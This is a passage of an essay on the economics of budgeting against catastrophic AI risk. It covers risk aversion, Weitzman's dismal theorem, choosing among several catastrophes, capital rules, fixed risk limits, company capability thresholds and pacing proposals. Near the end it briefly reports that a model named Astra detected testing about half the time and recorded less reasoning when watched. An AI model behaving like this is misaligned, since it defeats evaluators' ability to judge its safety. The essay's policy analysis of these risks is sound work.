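Supporters of budgeting by expected cost have two replies to the charge that safety means delay. First, the halving of mortality is a guess about benefits, and it deserves as much suspicion as a guess about extinction. New drugs also need years of trials, so a pause in AI development might not postpone them by the same amount. Second, much of the spending they propose need not slow anything. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would pay for research on making systems do what people intend, research on how the systems work internally, and work on rules and institutions. If a measure does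 cause delay, an official can put a price on it and subtract that from the benefits. With a break-even reduction of 1 in 65,000, the $10 billion could cause some delay and still pass a cost-benefit test, but by the same arithmetic a year's delay, at 0.32 points, would outweigh that reduction many times over.

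## The case for giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Critics of budgeting by expected cost argue that it leads society to spend too little on losses that would take a large share of what people have, strike everyone at once or be irreversible. They argue that a budget for such losses should include a margin above the expected cost.

### Risk aversion

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so each further dollar of loss hurts more than the one before. Economists usually describe this with the formula

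u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η),

where u(c) is again the benefit, or utility, of consumption c. The number η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. With η = 2 the formula becomes −1/c, and someone whose consumption halves values the next dollar four times as much as before.

Suppose a country consumes $10 trillion a year and faces either a 9% chance of losing 1% of a year's consumption or a 0.1% chance of losing 90% of it. The expected loss is $9 billion either way. With η = 2 and normal consumption set to 1, the utility of consuming c is −1/c, so expected utility under the severe risk is −(0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10) = −1.009. Paying a share w of consumption to remove the risk gives a utility of −1/(1 − w). The two are equal when w is 0.89%, so the country would pay up to $89 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other values of η.

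| Risk aversion (η) | Most it would pay to remove a 9% chance of losing 1% | Most it would pay to remove a 0.1% chance of losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected cost) | $9.0 billion | $9 billion |
| 1 | $9.0 billion | $23 billion |
| 2 | $9.1 billion | $89 billion |
| 3 | $9.1 billion | $461 billion |

The margin is negligible for the mild risk but very large for the severe one, and it depends heavily on η. Martin and Pindyck (2015) report in *Averting Catastrophes* that estimates of η in finance and macroeconomics range from 2 to 5, or higher.

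Even the $1 trillion loss in the earlier example is small relative to the US economy, which is about $30 trillion. If the whole country shared the loss evenly, an η of 2 would raise its weight by only about 3%. Risk aversion justifies a large extra weight when a loss takes much of the economy, or when it falls on a few people or firms who get no help.

Help is scarce when a disaster affects everyone at once. After a hurricane, taxpayers and insurers elsewhere pay for much of the rebuilding. A correlated failure of AI systems would leave fewer unaffected people to pay.

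Irreversible harm adds a further reason for caution. Suppose a developer can publish a model that anyone may copy, so nobody can recall it. Publishing it has an 80% chance of bringing $10 billion of benefits and a 20% chance of doing $30 billion of harm, so publishing now is worth $2 billion on average (0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $30 billion). If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay would cost a tenth of the benefits, waiting is worth $7.2 billion on average (0.8 × $9 billion), because the developer would publish only if the model were beneficial. Analysts often compare only "publish" with "never publish" and miss the value of waiting. A careful expected-cost analysis would include it, so this argument does not require abandoning averages.

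### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that when nobody knows how widely outcomes could vary, and losses have no clear limit, ordinary economic reasoning can imply that protection is worth an unlimited amount of money.

Weitzman considers two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. He sets present consumption to 1 and writes future consumption as C, with Y = ln C as its growth. He then asks how much present consumption people would give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. The answer is the average value of that unit across all possible futures:

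price = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)],

where β is a discount for the delay and E means the average. A guaranteed unit is worth most in the futures where people have least.

If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

price = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

But people don't know s. They have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior beliefs, whose strength Weitzman represents by a number k. They must therefore average over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails. Far from the center, the probability of an outcome y shrinks only in proportion to |y|^−(n+k).

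The price is then an average of values that grow exponentially as y falls, weighted by probabilities that shrink only like a power of y. Take η = 2 and n + k = 10. Between y = −10 and y = −20, the probability density falls by a factor of about 1,000 (2¹⁰), while the value of the guaranteed unit rises by a factor of about 485 million (e²⁰). Each step further out adds more to the average than the one before, so the average is infinite. With more data, this growth begins further out, but it still begins, because any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about s.

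Weitzman makes the price finite again by setting a floor under consumption, a level at which society in effect dies. The floor depends on a number λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the chance of collapse, like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilisation. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the estimated value of one person's life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption there is about a hundred times as valuable as at the 1% floor.

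Weitzman's dismal theorem states that, however much data people have, the price grows without limit as λ grows. Officials therefore still have to judge how bad the end of civilisation would be, even if they collect more observations. Weitzman describes this as a generalised precautionary principle, and he draws the unusual conclusion that a disaster matters more when estimates of its probability are vaguer. He confines the result to risks whose total damage has no known limit, which excludes hazards that threaten only a small part of a person's or a society's assets.

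### Nordhaus's and Pindyck's replies

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, accepted that tail events can matter enormously but disputed how often Weitzman's dismal theorem applies. In a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that the theorem requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption to shrink slowly.

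Nordhaus tests the first assumption with an asteroid that would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the standard formula, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20, or 1 in a number with a million zeros. Nobody behaves like that, and he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The theorem's arithmetic supports this. In the example above, y = −10 means that someone who now consumes $56,000 a year would have about $2.50 a year. The infinite price comes entirely from outcomes in which everyone would already be dead, but the formula still counts each further loss as worse.

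On the second assumption, Nordhaus examined 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured how quickly large falls in output become rarer as they get deeper. He concludes that the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which he considers higher than people's observed risk aversion. But his condition seems to mix two definitions. His exponent of 3 describes the probability of a fall at least as deep as a given size, while his formula needs the density, whose exponent is one lower. On a consistent definition the threshold is about 3, and his estimates for the deepest falls would put it near 2.4. Both figures lie within the range that Martin and Pindyck report. His data also come from countries that could trade with their neighbours as they recovered, so they are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse.

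The more damaging objection to the theorem therefore concerns utility. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, developed it in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite even with a heavy tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. As an invented example, suppose one risk is a 0.1% chance that consumption falls to 1% of normal, and another is a 2% chance that it falls to 20%. With η = 2 and no ceiling, the rare collapse adds 10 to the average value of a guaranteed unit (0.001 × 10,000) and the milder disaster adds 0.5 (0.02 × 25). If the value of a unit cannot exceed 100 times normal, the collapse adds only 0.1, a fifth of what the milder disaster adds.

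Weitzman had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone can replace infinity with a large number by adding a ceiling or floor, but that the size of the number depends on a bound nobody can justify precisely. Weitzman (2011) later added that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### What the theorem means for AI

Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" beside asteroids among the exotic events that deserve attention, and AI fits Weitzman's description because there are few observations and no known limit on the damage. Even so, avoiding an AI catastrophe isn't worth an infinite amount, because the worst case is extinction and people put a finite value on avoiding their own deaths. In Jones's model that value is about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying it by the probability of extinction gives an ordinary expected cost, but the result depends almost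 entirely on those two numbers, and both are uncertain.

Weitzman's argument rules out some common shortcuts. One is to ignore events below a chosen probability. Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with lower and lower cut-offs, as a planner might do for earthquakes, to see whether the recommended policy stops changing. In the three-outcome example, a planner who stopped at a cut-off of 1% a year would miss nearly all of the expected cost. Another shortcut is to budget on the typical expert's opinion. If half of a group of equally credible experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and half put it at 10%, the average is about 5%. However low the sceptical half's estimate, the average can't fall below 5%, which is half of the other group's estimate.

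Nordhaus's remaining objection, that the dismal theorem contains no policies, matters most for a budget. The theorem gives the price of a guaranteed unit of consumption, but an official needs to know what a programme would change. If no programme could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the asteroid budget, even if they could destroy civilisation. Likewise, giving extra weight to an AI catastrophe makes a programme more valuable only to the extent that it reduces the risk of that catastrophe.

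### Several catastrophes at once

If every open-ended risk justified unlimited spending, a government facing AI, pandemics and nuclear war could not choose among them. Martin and Pindyck study how to choose among catastrophes that are severe but have a finite cost, so their model excludes loss distributions with tails heavy enough to make the cost infinite.

They begin with a small case. Two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Consumption today is 1 and η is 2, so welfare is minus the sum of 1/c for today and 1/c for the future. Preventing a catastrophe costs a fixed share of consumption in both periods. Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one of the two and up to 60% to prevent both. Suppose the cost is 35% for each:

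| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption in the future | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test alone, since its 40% benefit exceeds its 35% cost, yet society does best by preventing only one catastrophe. After paying for one project, people have less to spend, so they feel each further sacrifice more. The second project is then worth only 33% of remaining consumption, (60% − 40%) ÷ (1 − 40%), and still costs 35%.

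The general rule uses two quantities for each catastrophe, one for the benefit and one for the cost:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Here w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent the catastrophe, and τ is the share that prevention costs. The best set of projects is the one that gives the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s).

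Under the rule, the benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply. Martin and Pindyck say that it may be right to prevent only three of five catastrophes, even when each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Suppose there are five identical catastrophes with η = 2, w = 40% and τ = 20%, so that each project is worth twice its cost. Then B is 0.667 and K is 0.25. Preventing one, two, three, four or five of them gives scores of 1.33, 1.49, 1.54, 1.50 and 1.42, so preventing three is best.

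Tackling the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In one of their examples, the largest project would cost a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while two smaller projects would each cost a fifth and are each worth three-eighths. The largest is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33, but the two smaller ones together score 1.41, more than any set that includes the largest.

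Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to figures for seven real hazards, including a "mega-virus", nuclear terrorism and climate change. With η = 2, society should prevent five of the seven and leave out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, which would be very damaging but is unlikely in any year, and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call the figures speculative and largely illustrative.

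AI is not on their list, but the rule can be applied to an additional AI project. If society has already paid for the best set, the AI project's B ÷ K must exceed 1 plus the sum of the Bs already secured. From their figures, that threshold is about 1.45 with η = 2 and about 4.8 with η = 4. For a small project, B ÷ K is nearly the same as benefit divided by cost. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI, which broke even if it cut the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points, would therefore need to cut it by about 0.0022 points with η = 2 or 0.0074 points with η = 4. Those are still small reductions, so competition from other catastrophes only slightly weakens the case for modest AI spending. It matters far more for budgets of several percent of GDP.

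Governments are also far from funding the whole set, which would permanently cost about 11% of consumption with η = 2. The dangers that governments leave unaddressed make each remaining project more valuable, because those dangers make people poorer on average and increase the harm from any further loss. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) describes the reverse effect, in which a society that had just removed the threat of climate catastrophe would be willing to pay less for asteroid defence.

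For AI, the hardest part of using this method may be listing the catastrophes. An AI-assisted attack with an engineered virus is both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, so counting it twice would overstate the benefits of prevention. Martin and Pindyck handle such overlaps by grouping together the hazards that one measure would reduce. For instance, the benefits of better detection of new pathogens would include reducing harm from both natural and AI-assisted outbreaks. Their model cannot represent extinction, because they assume that catastrophes can recur and that some consumption always remains.

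### Precaution and the worst case

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later led the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposed a rule that governments should take precautions against catastrophic worst cases even when they cannot assign them reliable probabilities. He wrote that people often fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Part of the rule's apparent extra weight corrects for these two problems, so it only raises spending to the level that expected cost already requires. Sunstein also based the rule on the difference between a known probability and real uncertainty, in which nobody can say how likely the worst case is.

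A stricter rule, maximin, ignores probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The Center for Progressive Reform's *On Buying Insurance and Ignoring Cost-Benefit Analysis* defends something close to this for climate change. It recommends basing policy on the credible worst case instead of the expected or most likely outcome, and compares this with insuring a house that will probably not burn down.

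The comparison with home insurance supports giving the worst outcomes some extra weight, but not a strict maximin rule. Like the risk-averse country in the table, homeowners pay somewhat more than their expected loss, but they would refuse a premium close to the price of the house. Under strict maximin, they would pay almost any premium, whether the chance of a fire was 1 in 300 or 1 in 300 billion.

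Precaution can also lead to catastrophe. Sunstein himself argued in earlier work that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Suppose a government bans advanced AI because the worst result of developing it is extinction. The worst result of the ban might be a pandemic that AI-designed vaccines would have stopped, or a less careful country building the same systems first. If either of these could also end in extinction, the two options rank equally under maximin, which then gives no guidance.

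The word "credible" might break the tie, since a government could dismiss one of these stories as too far-fetched, but that is itself a judgement of probability. Sunstein's principle is more usable because it lets officials weigh a precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates. To do that, however, they need at least rough probabilities, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary. Its advice is clearest for measures that carry little catastrophic risk of their own, such as testing a model before release or improving its security against theft.

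### The limits of cost-benefit analysis

Susan Rose-Ackerman, a professor of law and political science at Yale, thinks the search for the right margin is a mistake, though she supports cost-benefit analysis for ordinary regulation. In *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place* (2011), she argues that the method resembles a company's choice of investments, which works when a project is small and the rest of the world stays the same. A decision that could change the whole economy, or cause irreversible harm to later generations, meets neither condition.

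The value of a distant benefit depends heavily on the discount rate, and economists do not agree on the rate. A benefit of $1 that arrives in 50 years is worth 23 cents today at a rate of 3% and 5 cents at 6%. The usual defence of discounting is that money invested today will grow and can compensate people later. Rose-Ackerman argues that this reasoning is irrelevant if few people may be alive to receive the money.

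She would require a formal analysis when a rule corrects a market failure, the regulated firms are small relative to the economy, and either most effects arrive within 50 years or the policy is reversible. Under those conditions, an agency could still analyse a measure against a $1 billion AI-assisted cyberattack. A measure against extinction fails the reversibility test, even if the danger is only a few years away and discounting hardly matters.

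For decisions outside the limits of cost/benefit analysis, economists would still estimate costs and risks and find the cheapest way to reach a goal, but elected politicians would choose the goal. Rose-Ackerman (2016) adds in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* that politicians should seek the public's views on the trade-offs, because no calculation can reduce the values at stake to a single recommendation.

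Rose-Ackerman's argument is persuasive about who should choose η, λ or the value of future generations, since each reflects a moral attitude and cannot come from data alone. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. A legislature that decides to protect the public from AI catastrophe still has to choose between $1 billion and $100 billion, and it will want to know what each sum would achieve. Her advice on ordinary rules, that analysts vary the disputed assumptions and report whether the best option changes, seems useful here too. If a measure is worthwhile for every η from 1 to 4, politicians need not settle on one value.

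### Capital requirements in finance

Financial regulators already give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they decide how much capital banks and insurers must hold. Capital is money from the owners that can absorb losses before customers lose anything, and the required amount depends on a measure of the tail of the loss distribution.

The Basel Committee changed its market-risk rules to replace a 99% value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. The change makes almost no difference for losses that follow a bell curve, since the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the average. Expected shortfall is higher when the tail is heavy.

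EU insurers, by contrast, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years under the Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016. This is a 99.5% value at risk, so it has the weakness that bank supervisors wanted to remove. An insurer carrying only the risk in the three-outcome example would need $1 billion. Switzerland sets insurers' capital by expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years, which in the example is $100.9 billion.

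The capital can sit in government bonds, so the yearly cost of holding it is only the extra return that investors demand for putting it at risk. If that extra return is 5%, holding $100.9 billion costs about $5 billion a year. Adding the expected loss of $1.05 billion brings the yearly price of carrying the risk to about $6.1 billion, nearly six times the expected loss. Insurers set premiums in much the same way. This method puts a figure on the extra weight given to the tail without requiring anyone to choose η, though someone still has to choose the 1%.

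An AI developer could in principle face the same rule, which would give it more reason to prevent a catastrophe. Halving the chance of the $1 trillion loss would cut its capital requirement from $100.9 billion to about $51 billion and save it $2.5 billion a year. The developer would then pay up to $3 billion a year for that reduction in risk, compared with the $500 million that expected cost alone justifies.

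The same rule would reward a developer for merely claiming that the risk had halved. Bank supervisors can check such claims because banks gain or lose money every trading day. Losses should exceed a one-day 99% value at risk on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. A bank whose losses exceed it on ten has a faulty model. No similar check exists for a loss expected once in a thousand years. Supervisors could set the probability themselves, or charge a fixed amount of capital for each highly capable model, but the amount would reflect their judgement more than evidence about a particular developer's safety.

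A developer also lacks the pool of independent risks that makes capital affordable for an insurer, since its largest risks may all come from one model. Its shares would be a poor substitute for bonds, because their value depends on future profits that would probably disappear after a catastrophe it had caused. Buying insurance would pass the capital requirement to insurers, which have limited capacity to cover AI losses.

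Capital therefore suits AI losses of perhaps a few billion dollars, which a large developer could survive and for which victims could receive payment.

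## The case for fixed limits on risk

Supporters of fixed limits first decide the highest risk society will accept, then budget whatever it costs to stay below that level. In the three-outcome example, meeting a limit of 0.01% a year on the $1 trillion loss would avoid $900 million of expected loss a year. If the cheapest way to meet the limit cost $3 billion a year, an official budgeting by expected cost would reject it. Under the limit, the developer would have to pay the $3 billion or stop.

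The main argument for limits is that they protect people who bear a risk they did not choose. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across everybody, so large gains to a company's customers can outweigh a high risk of death for its neighbours. A limit caps the neighbours' risk however much the customers gain.

### Limits in other industries

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out in 2001 how it judges whether a risk is tolerable. It regards a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and a risk below a much lower level as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

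The law sets no figure for gross disproportion. Cost-to-benefit ratios from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station ranged from 2 for low risks to the public to 10 for high risks. In the example, halving the chance of the $1 trillion loss is worth $500 million a year, so at a ratio of 10 the developer would have to spend up to $5 billion a year on that reduction.

| Who or what the limit covers | Highest acceptable risk |
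|---|---|
| British worker, risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British member of the public, risk of death from an activity imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Level that the HSE regards as broadly acceptable for either | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accident that kills 50 or more people at one British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| US resident near a nuclear plant, risk of prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
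| Damage to the core of a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |
| Each type of system failure that could destroy an airliner | about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

The two nuclear figures are goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not conditions of a licence. American and European aviation regulators apply the airliner figure when they certify a new design.

Limits on individual risk can miss a catastrophe altogether. At $10 million a life, the $1 trillion loss is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Spread evenly over 340 million Americans, a 0.1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths gives each person a risk of 1 in 3.4 million, which the HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. Some regulators therefore also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen. They estimate F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, and require it to stay below a line:

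F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^a.

C sets the overall strictness of the limit, and a sets how quickly tolerance falls as deaths rise. With a = 1, the limit allows accidents that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people to cause as many deaths on average as accidents that kill 10 to 100. With a = 2, it allows them to cause only a hundredth as many. The Netherlands long used a = 2 as a guide for hazardous sites. It tolerated an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years.

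Extending the HSE's 50-death limit with a = 1 gives a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths, so the risk in the example is 10,000 times too high. The Dutch limit for the same number of deaths is 1 in 10 trillion a year. Regulators set these limits for chemical plants, and for harms this large they amount to a ban, because nobody could show that an activity met them.

A limit on individual risk is enough for extinction because everyone would die together. Jones's baseline of a 1% chance over ten years gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times the HSE's limit for the public.

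### Thresholds set by AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most have based these thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, classify these capability thresholds as a kind of limit on risk, because a company may proceed if its model is below the threshold or if it has added adequate safeguards. They add that the practical reason for using them is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk.

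Setting a capability threshold still requires some view of how much risk is too much. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gives OpenAI only 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company does not explicitly link that definition to its capability thresholds.

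Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of three companies and found large differences.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None since February 2026 | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: breaks into many hardened critical systems without human help |
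| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for help to expert teams with weapons far worse than Covid-19 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Automated AI research | Double the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

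Differences between companies' risk thresholds mattered in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could tighten. For cyberattacks, enhanced safeguards would apply if a model ever completes the simulated attack with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). They add a statistical test so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result, but a single success is enough to meet the test they chose. A model that succeeds 5% of the time also has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and staying below the threshold.

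For automated AI research, the proposed line is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's, if Anthropic's doubling has to last a year. Three months at five times the usual speed (4 × 3) and a year at twice the usual speed (1 × 12) both bring 12 extra months of progress. On a composite of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved by 43.6 points a year in the 134 days before Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, well below the line.

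They give no number for biological weapons. Calculating one would require estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that now stop most attackers, such as obtaining materials and stabilising a pathogen, and nobody has published those estimates.

### A worked limit for cyberattacks

The expected-harm calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* separates the harm that criminals would cause anyway from the harm that AI adds. One of its ten types of attack is enterprise ransomware, in which criminals lock a large firm's systems and demand payment. Without AI, the calculation assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each:

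50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion.

If a company offered a model like Mythos Preview to the public online, the calculation assumes 10% more attempts. Of these, 60% would succeed, the model's success rate in the simulated attack:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion.

Across all ten types, AI adds $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. If the acceptable addition is $1 billion a year, then

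$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.5%,

so the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to 1.5% of what a public service would give them. Identity checks, monitoring and better protection against theft of the model could all contribute. Anterola and colleagues estimate that limiting the model to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion a year.

They describe nearly all the inputs as their own guesses. The $500 billion baseline comes from a separate study with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the 1.5% could be as low as 0.7% or as high as 7.4%. The calculation also assumes that existing criminals get no help from the model. If they too succeeded 60% of the time, total ransomware harm would be $132 billion and the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation leaves out the use of AI for defence, which would reduce the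 harm. If defenders blocked all the added harm from the simplest attacks, about $18 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

The $1 billion limit and the capability threshold are also inconsistent. On the same figures, a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion a year, 50 times the limit, yet would not trigger the proposed safeguards. Anterola and colleagues say the threshold does not depend on the dollar calculation. This means that errors in the dollar figures do not affect the threshold, but also that nobody has derived it from an acceptable level of harm.

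### A monthly ceiling on existential risk

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI development, or controlling how soon developers build more capable systems. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded that August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes domestic regulations. One would cap the existential risk that each leading company may cause, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging compliance.

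By the standards of other industries, 1% a month is extraordinarily high. Over a year it comes to

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%,

more than 1,000 times the HSE's limit for a member of the public. The proposal makes sense only if the alternative is much worse. The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Many others think the danger is far smaller.

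### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

The same proposal includes an estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies halted. A government might therefore promise both to keep risk below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when it can keep both promises. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The monthly risk of catastrophe is

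risk = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the danger of operating it, and k(F) × speed is the danger of advancing beyond it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the risk.

In Gan's scenario, the final model without any safety knowledge would have an h of 2.82 a month. The industry ceiling is 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Safety research must therefore cut the danger by a factor of 57, which takes

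S = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) = 4.05.

If all computing power goes to safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month in Gan's central case, so it takes at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05. Development would take 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, so 30 months are available. If safety research is less productive than in the central case, the minimum time rises in proportion.

| Productivity of safety research (central case = 1) | Minimum time to learn enough | Can the developer meet both the ceiling and the deadline? |
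|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Yes, just |
| 0.6 | 28.7 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34.4 months | No |

If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30), the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy, because it cannot produce the knowledge in time even if it does nothing else.

Gan constructs a policy that keeps both promises at a productivity of 0.69. The developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so scheduled research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers get no service for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they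 would have had. If productivity is known to be at least 1, the smallest loss under a policy of this type is 4.1%.

A one-year pause is not enough by itself. If the developer then went back to spending its usual 5% of computing power on safety, productivity would have to be 1.08, above the central case, for the pause to be enough. Slowing down can also add danger. If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares of computing power that stretched development to 30 months would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

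These figures are illustrative judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan also set the ceiling so that, in the central case, a developer that slowed down only on reaching it would use exactly a year of delay. The conclusion is sensitive to both choices. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe were 10% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum learning time would be about 6 months, and both promises could be kept at much lower productivity.

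A government cannot guarantee both a strict ceiling on risk and a short delay unless it has evidence that safety research works at least moderately well. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the risk. Rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. In a companion paper, Gan considers whether the computing power for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from research on stronger models.

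### Costs and benefits

The most common economic objection to a limit is that it leaves out what is lost by obeying it. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing AI should not be taken lightly because of benefits such as new cures and robotic labour. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, they and their colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They prefer measures that do little harm even if the danger proves unlikely.

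A limit can also lead to too little spending. A developer already at 0.009% a year would meet the 0.01% limit in the example and have no reason to do more, even if $10 million would halve the remaining risk and avoid $45 million of expected loss.

The HSE's method addresses the problem of too little spending, because an employer below the upper limit must still make any risk reduction whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Excessive cost is a harder problem. Supporters can reply that society considers benefits when it chooses the limit. For example, the HSE tolerates ten times more risk for workers, who are paid and can leave, than for neighbours. But anyone who used Jones's earlier work on the benefits of AI to choose a limit would first have to decide how much people value extra consumption, because the acceptable risk depends heavily on it.

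The case for fixed limits is strongest where harm rises steeply once risk passes a certain point, or where the people who would die gain little from the activity. Charging a fixed price for risk leaves the total risk uncertain, whereas a fixed limit makes the cost uncertain instead. When the harm is irreversible, spending more than expected is usually better than taking on more risk than expected.

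### Probabilities that nobody can check

An inspector can't observe a risk of 1% a month. A company would have to operate for 298 months, or about 25 years, without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its monthly risk was below 1% (0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 5%). Its models would have changed many times by then.

Testing is not an easy substitute for fixed limits. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

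Engineers in other industries have the same difficulty, since no manufacturer can fly a new airliner for a billion hours before selling it. They calculate the risk from known failure rates of parts and apply design rules, such as requiring that no single failure can destroy the aircraft. Even then, the calculations can be too optimistic. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, which is two and a half times the US goal.

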